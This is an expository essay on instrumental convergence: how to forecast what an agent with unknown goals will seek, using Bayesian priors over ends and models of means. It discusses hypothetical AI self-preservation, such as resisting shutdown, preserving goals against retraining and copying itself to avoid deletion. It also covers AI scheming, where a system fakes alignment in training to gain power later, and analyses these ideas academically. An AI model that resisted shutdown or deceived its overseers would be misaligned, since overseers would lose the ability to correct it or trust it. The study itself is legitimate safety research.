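# Predicting What an Agent Will Seek When Its Goals Are Unknown

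## The forecasting problem and the beliefs it needs

An observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing what it ultimately wants. A company that keeps its plans secret will probably still want cash, and an army will want supply lines whatever its war aims are. Such forecasts work because agents with widely different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, a claim that philosophers and computer scientists call *instrumental convergence*.

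Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* describes explorers who land on a distant planet and find a structure of giant metal pipes, occasionally crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. The explorers can't tell what the structure is for, but they conclude that some intelligence built it. Efficient manufacturing often involves mining a material in one place and moving it to another, which pipes do well. The best size and position for a pipe don't change over time, so a hard material like metal suits it. Many kinds of operations need energy, and a superconducting cable looks like an efficient way to carry it. A builder who wants diamonds and one who wants paperclips would both need to move energy, even though their products have almost nothing in common.

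The explorers are reasoning from an effect to its cause, and Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for doing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a convenient version in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

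Suppose the explorers initially thought there was a one in a thousand chance of builders, and that geology alone would produce such cables on one planet in a million. They also need the probability of cables if there were builders, which they have to average over all the goals the builders might have had, since they don't know the actual one. If cables serve so many goals that this average is 0.3, the find is 300,000 times more probable with builders than without, and the odds move from about 1,000 to 1 against builders to about 300 to 1 in favour. If only one goal in ten thousand called for cables, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 against, and the explorers should keep looking for a geological explanation. They can be confident that there were builders without knowing their goal only because so many goals call for cables.

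The same average can also be used for prediction. Someone who knows that builders live on the next planet, but has seen nothing they have made, can take 0.3 as the probability of finding superconducting cables there.

### Agents, ends and means

An *agent* here is a system that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro calls this an intelligent system in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent can be made of anything. The *observer* is whoever makes the forecast.

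A *final goal*, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal*, or means, is something it pursues because that helps it achieve a final goal. Airplane passengers, for example, buy tickets because they want to be somewhere else, and would happily skip the purchase. Arbital jokingly argues that they must all enjoy buying tickets, since nobody gets on an airplane without buying one. An observer who sees an agent gathering money or fuel has no better reason to think that it wants them for their own sake.

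Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose the walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so the walker leaves it.

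A forecaster who knew the weather report and the exact order of the walker's preferences still could not predict whether the walker would take an umbrella, because the choice of means depends on how much more an agent wants one outcome than another.

Most of the formal work on this subject assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) admits in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this is a substantive assumption. But it concerns only how the agent chooses means to its ends, not what those ends are, since a utility function can rank outcomes in any order.

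An observer then needs two sets of beliefs. The *prior over ends* is the observer's probabilities for what the agent ultimately wants, before watching it act. The *model of means* covers which acts are open to the agent, what they lead to, what penalty each carries, and how much of this the agent knows. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the example of a golfer to show what a model of planning has to contain: the position of the ball, the clubs and shots available, the uncertainty about where each shot will land, and a penalty of one for every stroke. Someone who knew only that the player wanted a low score could not predict which club the player would use next.

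### The forecast as a weighted sum

Write *X* for the act to be forecast, such as acquiring some resource, *g* for a possible end and *m* for a possible account of the means. The forecast is

$$P(X)=\sum_{g,m}P(g,m)\,P(X\mid g,m)$$

The first factor, *P(g, m)*, is the probability that the agent has end *g* and that *m* is the right account of its means. It is a joint probability because the two can be correlated. For example, people who want gold are more likely than others to know where it is. If *g* and *m* are independent, the observer can multiply their separate probabilities. The second factor, *P(X | g, m)*, is the probability that the agent does *X* if it has end *g* and *m* is the right account of its means. The observer multiplies the two factors for each combination of *g* and *m*, then adds up the results to get the overall probability of *X*.

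This is the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as "mixing", and it applies to more than goals. Psychologists have used it to model how people predict one another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe compute the probability that an agent will take a given path through a new environment by averaging the predictions for each goal it might have, weighted by that goal's probability. In their model, the agent and the observer both know the layout, so the goal is the only uncertainty to average over.

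If the agent never erred, the second factor would be 1 or 0, except when acts tie. Baker and colleagues use a softer rule, in which an act's probability is proportional to exp(*βQ*). *Q* is the expected value of the state the act leads to, minus a penalty for the act, and *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two acts differ in *Q* by 1, an agent with *β* = 0 chooses at random, one with *β* = 1 takes the better act about 73% of the time, and one with *β* = 3 takes it about 95% of the time.

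After the agent has acted, the same *P(X | g, m)* serves as the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed act if the agent had a given end, and we use it in Bayes' theorem to revise the prior. Forecasting what an agent will do therefore requires the same probabilities as working out what it wants.

Suppose a stranger arrives in a mining town and an observer wants to predict whether she will buy a truck. She might have come to prospect for ore, haul goods or paint landscapes. The observer gives these goals probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and thinks a prospector would buy a truck with probability 0.9, a haulier with probability 0.8 and a painter with probability 0.1. A second observer agrees with the first about how likely each type of person is to buy a truck, but has heard that the town is popular with artists and gives the goals probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

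| End | Chance of buying a truck | First prior | Product | Second prior | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospecting | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Haulage | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Painting | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| **Forecast** | | | **0.71** | | **0.40** |

One observer expects a purchase and the other doesn't, even though they agree about what each kind of person would do. If painters had also been likely to buy trucks, with a probability of 0.8, the forecasts would have been 0.85 and 0.82, and the disagreement about the stranger's purpose would hardly have affected them. The more the possible goals call for the same means, the less accuracy an observer loses by not knowing which goal the person has.

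Both forecasts also assumed that a truck is of some use. Suppose that, under the first prior, there is a 25% chance that floods have washed out every road from the town, regardless of why the stranger came. If they have, she knows it and will buy a truck with probability 0.1, whether she prospects, hauls or paints. The forecast becomes 0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.56. It has dropped by 15 points even though the observer has learned nothing new about what she wants.

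### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The modern literature on instrumental convergence starts from two papers about artificial intelligence. The earlier, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

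Omohundro's stock example is a robot that wants only to win chess games. It has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play. A later version of the example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), adds that the robot has a reason to acquire money, which would buy chess books and tutors. If someone tried to make the robot care about checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. The argument doesn't depend on anything peculiar to chess.

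Omohundro also tries to explain how such a system would become rational. In the 2008 talk he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Agents whose preferences don't fit any utility function are open to such losses. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove these weaknesses as long as the repair didn't take too many resources, and would therefore behave more and more like an expected-utility maximiser. This step is weaker than the rest of his argument. Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses is enough to establish it, and an agent that never expects to meet anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them. The objection doesn't undermine the chess robot's reason to avoid being unplugged, since the robot only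 has to foresee what being unplugged would lead to.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the *instrumental convergence thesis* and gave it its usual statement. The thesis holds that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of realising its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom also argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, but he described three ways an observer could still predict what an agent will seek. The observer might know what the designers intended and trust them to have achieved it, or might know that the system is a copy of a human mind and has probably inherited human motives. An observer who knows neither can still predict that the agent is likely to pursue the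 instrumental goals that are useful for most final goals.

Bostrom discusses five kinds:

- **Survival.** An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there, even if it places no value on its own existence.
- **Goal preservation.** A future self will work for whatever goals it then has, so the present agent has reason to keep them as they are. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this matters more than the survival of any one copy.
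- **Cognitive improvement.** Better reasoning and more information lead to better decisions about almost anything.
- **Technology.** Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy, space and time can serve nearly any project, given the technology to use them.

Bostrom kept Omohundro's underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people have a good instrumental reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to. Bostrom also noted exceptions. An agent might take on a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make deals. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs much.

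According to the thesis, agents will probably pursue what would be useful to them, but a useful means can still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. The thesis also assumes a lot about means. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about how it would pursue them. In the mining town example, a modest doubt about the roads lowered the forecast by 15 points.

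Knowing that a wide range of final goals favour an action is also not enough to give an observer its probability. In the example, two of the three ends strongly favoured buying a truck, yet the second observer's forecast was 0.40. Arbital tries to make "wide range" more exact by imagining all the computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions. A strategy counts as convergent if, for at least 90% of these programs, the best plan the agent could find falls under that strategy. But there are vastly more long programs than short ones, so if each program counts once, the result depends almost entirely on the long, complicated goals. An observer who thinks real agents tend to have simple goals would have to give the shorter programs more weight, and might get a different answer.

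## Choosing a prior over the agent's ends

An observer predicting whether a stranger in a mining town will buy a truck can use past experience of prospectors, hauliers and painters. The observer may have no such experience with an unfamiliar kind of agent, such as an alien or a new AI system. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several priors for this situation, which can lead to very different forecasts.

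The usual starting point is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates it with an alien who offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty estimating how many paperclips each plan would produce and looking for plans that produced more. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way. In its strong form, the thesis holds that pursuing a strange goal intelligently is no harder, beyond whatever computation the goal itself requires.

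If the thesis is true, an observer can't rule out an end just because the agent is clever, and should spread the prior over many ends, including some that no human has ever had. Gallow goes further, writing that if we create a superintelligence without designing its desires, we should think of ourselves as sampling at random from the space of all possible desires. But the thesis is only about which agents can exist, so it doesn't imply that all ends are equally likely. Similarly, a printer can print any sequence of letters, but almost all printed books contain words.

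Gallow grants that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want that task than any of the countless alternatives, but he sets this worry aside to find out what would follow from ignorance alone. He answered an objection to his prior by saying that it was the most natural one he could come up with and asking which one he should use instead. The question is fair, because nobody can say which means an agent is "likely" to pursue without giving some weight to each of its possible ends.

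### Priors that favour no outcome

An *ignorance prior* is meant to favour no outcome over any other. Tarsney builds one for a finite list of at least three outcomes, with utilities between 0 and 1, and imposes three conditions. The prior must be *symmetric*, so that swapping the utilities of some outcomes gives a utility function as probable as the original. An agent that gives tea 0.9, coffee 0.2 and water 0 is then as likely as one that gives water 0.9, tea 0.2 and coffee 0. The prior must also be *regular*, giving some probability to every region of utility functions that has any volume, so that the observer rules out no kind of goal in advance. Finally, it must be *almost surely non-uniform*, giving probability zero to the utility functions that rate all outcomes the same, because Tarsney holds that something indifferent to everything has, in effect, no final goals and hardly counts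 as an agent.

Gallow sets different conditions, which concern *worlds*, or complete ways that things might turn out. First, the observer expects the agent's desires to be equally well satisfied at every world. Second, at each world, the agent's satisfaction is as likely to exceed this expected level by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. Third, the observer learns nothing about how much the agent likes some worlds from finding out how much it likes others.

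The simplest prior that meets both sets of conditions draws each outcome's utility independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Tarsney doesn't assume this prior because he wants to use only what ignorance about the agent's goals clearly justifies, and he doesn't think it justifies either uniformity or independence.

The extra assumptions can change a forecast. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain or toss a fair coin between B and C. If the observer draws the three utilities independently and uniformly, the agent takes A with probability 1/2. If the observer thinks such agents nearly always want one outcome and hardly care about the rest, but does not know which one, the probability is close to 1/3, because the agent takes A only if A is the outcome it wants. If the observer thinks such agents nearly always dread one outcome and are content with any other, but again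 does not know which, the probability is close to 2/3, because the agent takes A unless it dreads A.

All three observers can satisfy Tarsney's conditions, provided they leave a little probability for every other kind of utility function. None of them favours any outcome, but they disagree about how intensely agents want things, which decided whether the walker in the earlier example took an umbrella. Gallow's conditions exclude the obsessives and the dreaders, because learning that an agent is obsessed with A would tell the observer that it isn't obsessed with B. His conditions always give each of two acts like these a probability of 1/2, which makes them more useful for calculation. But an observer who has never met the agent has no obvious reason to exclude obsessives.

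### The chance that a step leads to the favourite

Some forecasts don't depend on how intensely the agent wants things. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, the observer's prior is symmetric, and two outcomes have no chance of tying for first place. Each outcome then has probability 1/*n* of being the agent's favourite. The agent must choose a step. One step leads to a position from which it can bring about any one of *k* outcomes for certain, and the alternatives lead to the other *n* − *k*. No step costs anything, and the agent knows where each one leads. It will take the step in question exactly when its favourite is among those *k* outcomes. Only one outcome can be the favourite, so we can add up their probabilities:

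$$P(\text{step})=\underbrace{\frac1n+\dots+\frac1n}_{k\text{ terms}}=\frac{k}{n}$$

Suppose a machine can switch itself off for good, or stay on and do one of three jobs: pump water, grind corn or saw wood. If each of these four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers, it stays on with probability 3/4, because three of them require staying on. With 99 jobs, that probability would be 99/100. This is the simplest argument that an agent with unknown ends will probably keep itself running, and it needs no assumption about whether the agent is an obsessive.

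It does need a list of outcomes, and the probabilities depend on how the observer divides up the possible futures, which is called the *outcome partition*. Suppose the machine has a lamp, which it can leave red, green or dark when it switches itself off. An observer who treats these as separate outcomes now has six, three of which involve switching off. The probability of switching off has doubled to 3/6, although the lamp has nothing to do with pumping, grinding or sawing.

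| Outcomes on the observer's list | Number | Chance of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Off; on | 2 | 1/2 |
| Off; three jobs | 4 | 1/4 |
| Off with a red, green or dark lamp; three jobs | 6 | 1/2 |
| Off; three jobs, each at one of ten speeds | 31 | 1/31 |

If the machine doesn't care about the lamp, the three ways of being off share a single utility. The observer then has only four utilities to consider, and the probability of switching off returns to 1/4. An observer who is 90% sure that the machine doesn't care about the lamp, and otherwise treats the colours as separate outcomes, should put the probability of switching off at 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.275.

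The right partition of futures depends on which differences the agent cares about, and that is a fact about its ends. An observer who gives every distinguishable future its own independent utility still assumes something about those ends, namely that the machine cares as much about the colour of its lamp as about whether it runs at all.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this to object to a well-known model by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. In the example he discusses, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues counted the ways of reassigning rewards among the states and proved that at least as many favour entering a room over shutting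 down as favour the reverse.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. Each state could stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland in one step, but it can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there.

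Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy remedy for the danger that they refuse to shut down. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly, then they are no longer inferring what agents will do from the number of states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply.

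The reply is surely right that few agents would care which sheep came next, so Dreamland should count as roughly one outcome, just as a machine that is off should count as one whatever the colour of its lamp. But an observer can reasonably count pumping water and sawing wood separately, because they are different outcomes for anyone who is thirsty. The observer still can't read the count off a diagram of the environment and claim that it follows purely from ignorance of the agent's goals.

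### The principle of indifference

Philosophers have long argued about the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the difficulty. A circle passes through all three corners of an equilateral triangle, and someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

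One method is to choose both ends of the chord at random. With the triangle turned so that one corner is at one end of the chord, the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3. Another method is to choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the answer is 1/2. Or we could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. It would have to land inside a circle with half the radius, and therefore a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

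Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and the question doesn't determine which quantity to use. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* concludes that a "random" chord has no meaning until we know how someone picks it, and that the same is true of a "random" goal.

Utilities also raise a problem of scale, similar to the one in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes. If all we know is that the sides are at most a metre long, the chance that a side is under half a metre is 1/2 if we spread our probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes. Similarly, an observer could draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 but use their squares as the utilities. This would preserve the order of the outcomes, and therefore the *k*/*n* result, but the chance that the agent prefers A to a coin toss between B and C would fall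 from 0.5 to about 0.46. A different partition can change the forecast for the machine much more than this.

### Counting programs

Arbital's 90% test counts utility functions written as short programs, which avoids listing outcomes one by one. We choose a simple programming language, such as Turing machines or a stripped-down Python, and discard any program that would take unrealistically long to run. We also discard any program so irregular that an agent with realistic computing power could not search for plans that score well. The 90% threshold is arbitrary.

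Counting programs helps with the lamp example. A program of at most 1,000 bits can't store a separate utility for every possible arrangement of matter, so it must assign the same utility to enormous numbers of futures. Lamp colour affects utility only in programs whose instructions distinguish between colours. But the resulting prior is not symmetric, because it gives more probability to ends that a short rule can pick out, such as having many paperclips, than to wanting one particular arrangement of a billion grains of sand. That may well be an improvement, but it builds in a belief about what agents want.

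The weights determine how far the long programs dominate. Among strings 20 to 1,000 bits long, those longer than 990 bits get more than 99.9% of the total weight if every string has the same weight. If each additional bit halves a string's weight, every length gets the same total weight, so strings of up to 500 bits get about half of the total. Discarding the unworkable programs would change these proportions, but Arbital gives no estimate of how much.

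The language used to describe goals matters too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) considers a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to functions with shorter programs, as a model of the goals that machine learning might produce. There is some evidence that such systems are biased towards learning simple functions. But we can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as we like by changing the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. For example, a desire for paperclips would have a very short program on a computer with a built-in instruction for counting them. To get a definite probability, we would need to know which computer best represents the training process.

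Arbital's 90% test describes the whole space of possible agents and isn't meant to forecast what any particular laboratory will build. Designers might try to build an exception and succeed. If an oak tree is very important to you, it makes no difference to your decision that you would cut it down for the wood under most of the utility functions you could have had.

### Priors based on training

An observer who knows how an agent came about should use that knowledge. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, show one way to do so for *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. They assume that the agent ends up with a goal, represented as a reward for each state it might reach. They then define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals under which the agent's behaviour is optimal in every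 state it visited during training.

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behavior fit both wanting to reach the coin and wanting to reach the end. Both therefore belong to the set of possible goals. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. An observer who had watched only the training could have ruled out many goals, but couldn't have told which of these two the agent had.

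Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down, and assume it is equally likely to have any goal in the set. They prove that it will probably avoid shutdown. They take any goal that favours shutting down and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once but the other reward repeatedly, so if it cares enough about future rewards, the new goal favours staying on. The swap doesn't affect any state from the training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. With *n* such states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour staying on. For *n* = 3 that is 3/4, the same as for the machine with three jobs.

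The match arises because training has almost no effect on the calculation. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Since training gives no direct evidence about the rewards of the new states, an observer with a uniform prior over the set knows no more about them than before. In CoinRun, though, the agent's goal did carry over. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, and the agent still ran to the end when the coin was moved. A goal like "reach the end" or "reach coins" connects the rewards in new states to those in old ones, and an observer who swaps rewards freely between states ignores that connection. Krakovna and Kramar list both the uniform draw and the complete break with training among the simplifications they would like others to relax.

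Thorstad makes a similar point about swapping values. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A symmetric prior makes the reverse values just as likely. Adding blackmail and murder as options would reduce the probability that he helps her to 1/4, and adding more crimes would reduce it further. But Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have ended up with the reverse values, and the number of available crimes has little effect on how people turn out. He thinks the number of terrible things an intelligent system could do would likewise have at most a slight effect on it, if it had some ability to learn morality and was trained on reasonable though imperfect data.

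The example shows that the swapped values needn't be equally probable, but it provides no evidence about whether training shapes an AI system as reliably as upbringing shapes most people. To find that out, an observer would have to look at how trained systems behave in new situations.

### The dispute over counting arguments

One heated argument over these priors concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power to pursue its own. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith described a *counting argument* for expecting scheming. A system that earns high rewards honestly needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal later. There are therefore in some sense more possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training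 to produce one. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument, in which a neural network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right, whatever they output elsewhere, has more than 430 million digits. The proportion of these that also get at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should almost certainly fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

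Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. By rewarding networks for doing badly on examples held back from training, the experimenters found networks that were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad ones were close by. So training doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the data.

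The most direct reply, made by several commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay, is that the parody should count programs, or settings of a network's parameters, rather than functions, because many programs or settings can produce the same function. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A function that needs only 5 of those bits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs compute it. A function that needs 15 bits leaves 5 free, so only 32 programs compute it. If we pick a program at random, we are 1,024 times as likely to get the simpler function. This way of counting favours simple functions such as addition, and so predicts that networks will generalise. The commenters think it also predicts goals we wouldn't want, because there are so many such goals and some are very simple.

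Another commenter asks what the counting still adds once simplicity supplies the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Belrose and Pope also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, then calling a goal simple is just calling it likely.

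A more serious problem with the parody is that a schemer would generalise too. A network that has memorised 992 sums fails on the next one, but a capable schemer would keep answering correctly in tests for as long as that served its purpose. Good performance on new problems is therefore strong evidence against memorising but much weaker evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope have refuted a uniform prior over functions, but that alone can't support their conclusion that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

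That requires evidence about which goals training favours, and they offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, though they treat it only briefly. CoinRun provides more. According to one commenter, moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Countless bizarre goals would have fitted those levels equally well, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

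Belrose and Pope also doubt that the prior should be over goals. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If an AI system had a separate slot for its goal, and the rest of the system worked to achieve whatever was in the slot, then the goal would explain the system's behaviour and might qualify. But Belrose and Pope think a goal is usually just a convenient description of how a system behaves. They mention Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, and deny that there has to be a precise answer.

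A forecaster needn't settle whether the frog is after flies or black dots. If both ends would lead the frog to snap at the same things in every situation it will meet, the forecaster can treat them as one. They need separate probabilities only if the frog might meet a black dot that isn't a fly. Similarly, the two goals in CoinRun needed separate probabilities only once somebody might move the coin.

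The comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* discuss whether the choice of prior matters much in practice. One commenter argues that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless we built in very specific information in their favour. The author replies that this is itself a counting argument, applied to the ways of dividing up the possibilities. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times because it doesn't sample sequences at random. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works.

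An observer can use both kinds of evidence by dividing the prior between them. Suppose the machine's makers trained it to switch itself off when it finishes its work, and it has now finished. The observer thinks there is an 80% chance that the machine acquired this goal, and that if it did, it will switch off with probability 0.95. For the remaining 20%, the observer uses an ignorance prior. If that prior gives four outcomes equal probability, the overall probability of switching off is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81. Counting the lamp colours separately raises it only to 0.86. If the observer thought there was only a 30% chance that the machine acquired the goal, counting the colours separately would raise the probability from 0.46 to about 0.64.

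## Modelling which means work and what the agent knows

No prior over an agent's ends yields a forecast until the observer adds beliefs about which acts lead to which outcomes. Suppose a king wants gold and hires an alchemist to make it from lead. The recipe doesn't work, but the king thinks it does. A foreign envoy trying to predict the king's next move may or may not believe the recipe works. The king's belief determines whom he hires, and the chemistry of lead determines whether he gets any gold. The envoy's belief affects neither, but it is all he has to forecast with.

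An envoy who knows that alchemy can't make gold can predict that the treasury will stay empty. But he will be wrong about what the king does if he assumes that the king also knows this and so won't hire alchemists. A king who wanted gold for a cathedral would have hired the same alchemist as a king who wanted it for a war, so agents with different goals can converge on a means that helps none of them.

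Let *R* be some resource, *r* the observer's probability that *R* is the best means available to the agent, and *a* the probability that the agent judges this correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose the agent seeks *R* exactly when it thinks *R* is best. Then it seeks *R* either because *R* is best and it knows so, or because *R* isn't best and it wrongly thinks so:

$$P(\text{agent seeks }R)=ra+(1-r)(1-a)$$

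An observer who is 70% sure of *R*, and expects the agent to judge correctly 95% of the time, gets a forecast of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. If the agent is only guessing (*a* = 0.5), the forecast is 0.5 however sure the observer is of *R*. Even if the agent is never wrong, the forecast is only 0.7, because the observer is still unsure of *R*.

Sometimes the observer has direct evidence of what the agent believes. If the king owns forty books on alchemy, the envoy might put the probability that the king hires an alchemist at 0.9 whether or not the recipe works, so the envoy can make the prediction without knowing any chemistry.

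### How much a capable agent has to know

Bostrom expects forecasts based on instrumental reasons to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the means that serve its goal. In the formula, *a* rises towards 1.

An agent needs a good deal of understanding to recognise some means as useful. Arbital points out that a program won't see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more hardware. Training may also produce behaviour that leads to more hardware without this understanding. If programmers add hardware and the system starts to do better, training may reinforce whatever behaviour went with the addition. To predict what that system will seek, an observer would need to know its training history more than its beliefs.

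Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a limit on how wrong a competent agent can be about its surroundings. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and that the chance of an act having a given result in a given state never changes. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

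The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often the agent thinks a lever will open a gate. We set it the goal of pulling the lever 100 times and having the gate open either at most 60 times or more than 60 times, and its first move has to commit it to one or the other. An agent that picks "more than 60" is acting as if the gate opens more than about 60% of the time. We then raise or lower the 60 until the choice flips, which gives us an estimate of the probability the agent is acting on. A competent agent can't pick a much less likely side, so the estimate can't be far from the truth. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *p̂*, then

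$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a gate that opens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.03 if it can handle 501. The limit is much less informative for rare events. If the gate opens once in a hundred pulls, the 51-step agent could be off by 0.02, so it might act as if the gate never opened. Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing useful follows about an agent competent only at goals concerning the next step.

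*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, though the estimate is less accurate for agents that randomise. It also showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

These theorems support a value of *a* close to 1 for an agent that succeeds at many long tasks, when the question is about events that happen often in its usual surroundings. Several means on Bostrom's list are things an agent might do once, if ever, such as copying itself to another machine to avoid deletion. Competence at other tasks is weaker evidence that the agent knows how such an action would turn out. The theorems also don't show whether *R* is the best means, so they give no reason to change *r*.

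### Comparing a means with its rivals

To estimate *r*, an observer has to compare *R* with everything else the agent could do. In Arbital's example, someone who wants to get to San Francisco would do better to pay $20,000 for a plane ticket than to do nothing, but somebody else is selling a ticket for $400. People who argue that a means is convergent often show only that it is better than doing nothing. They need to show that no other means would serve most goals better, given everything else the agent cares about. Thorstad, for example, has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it.

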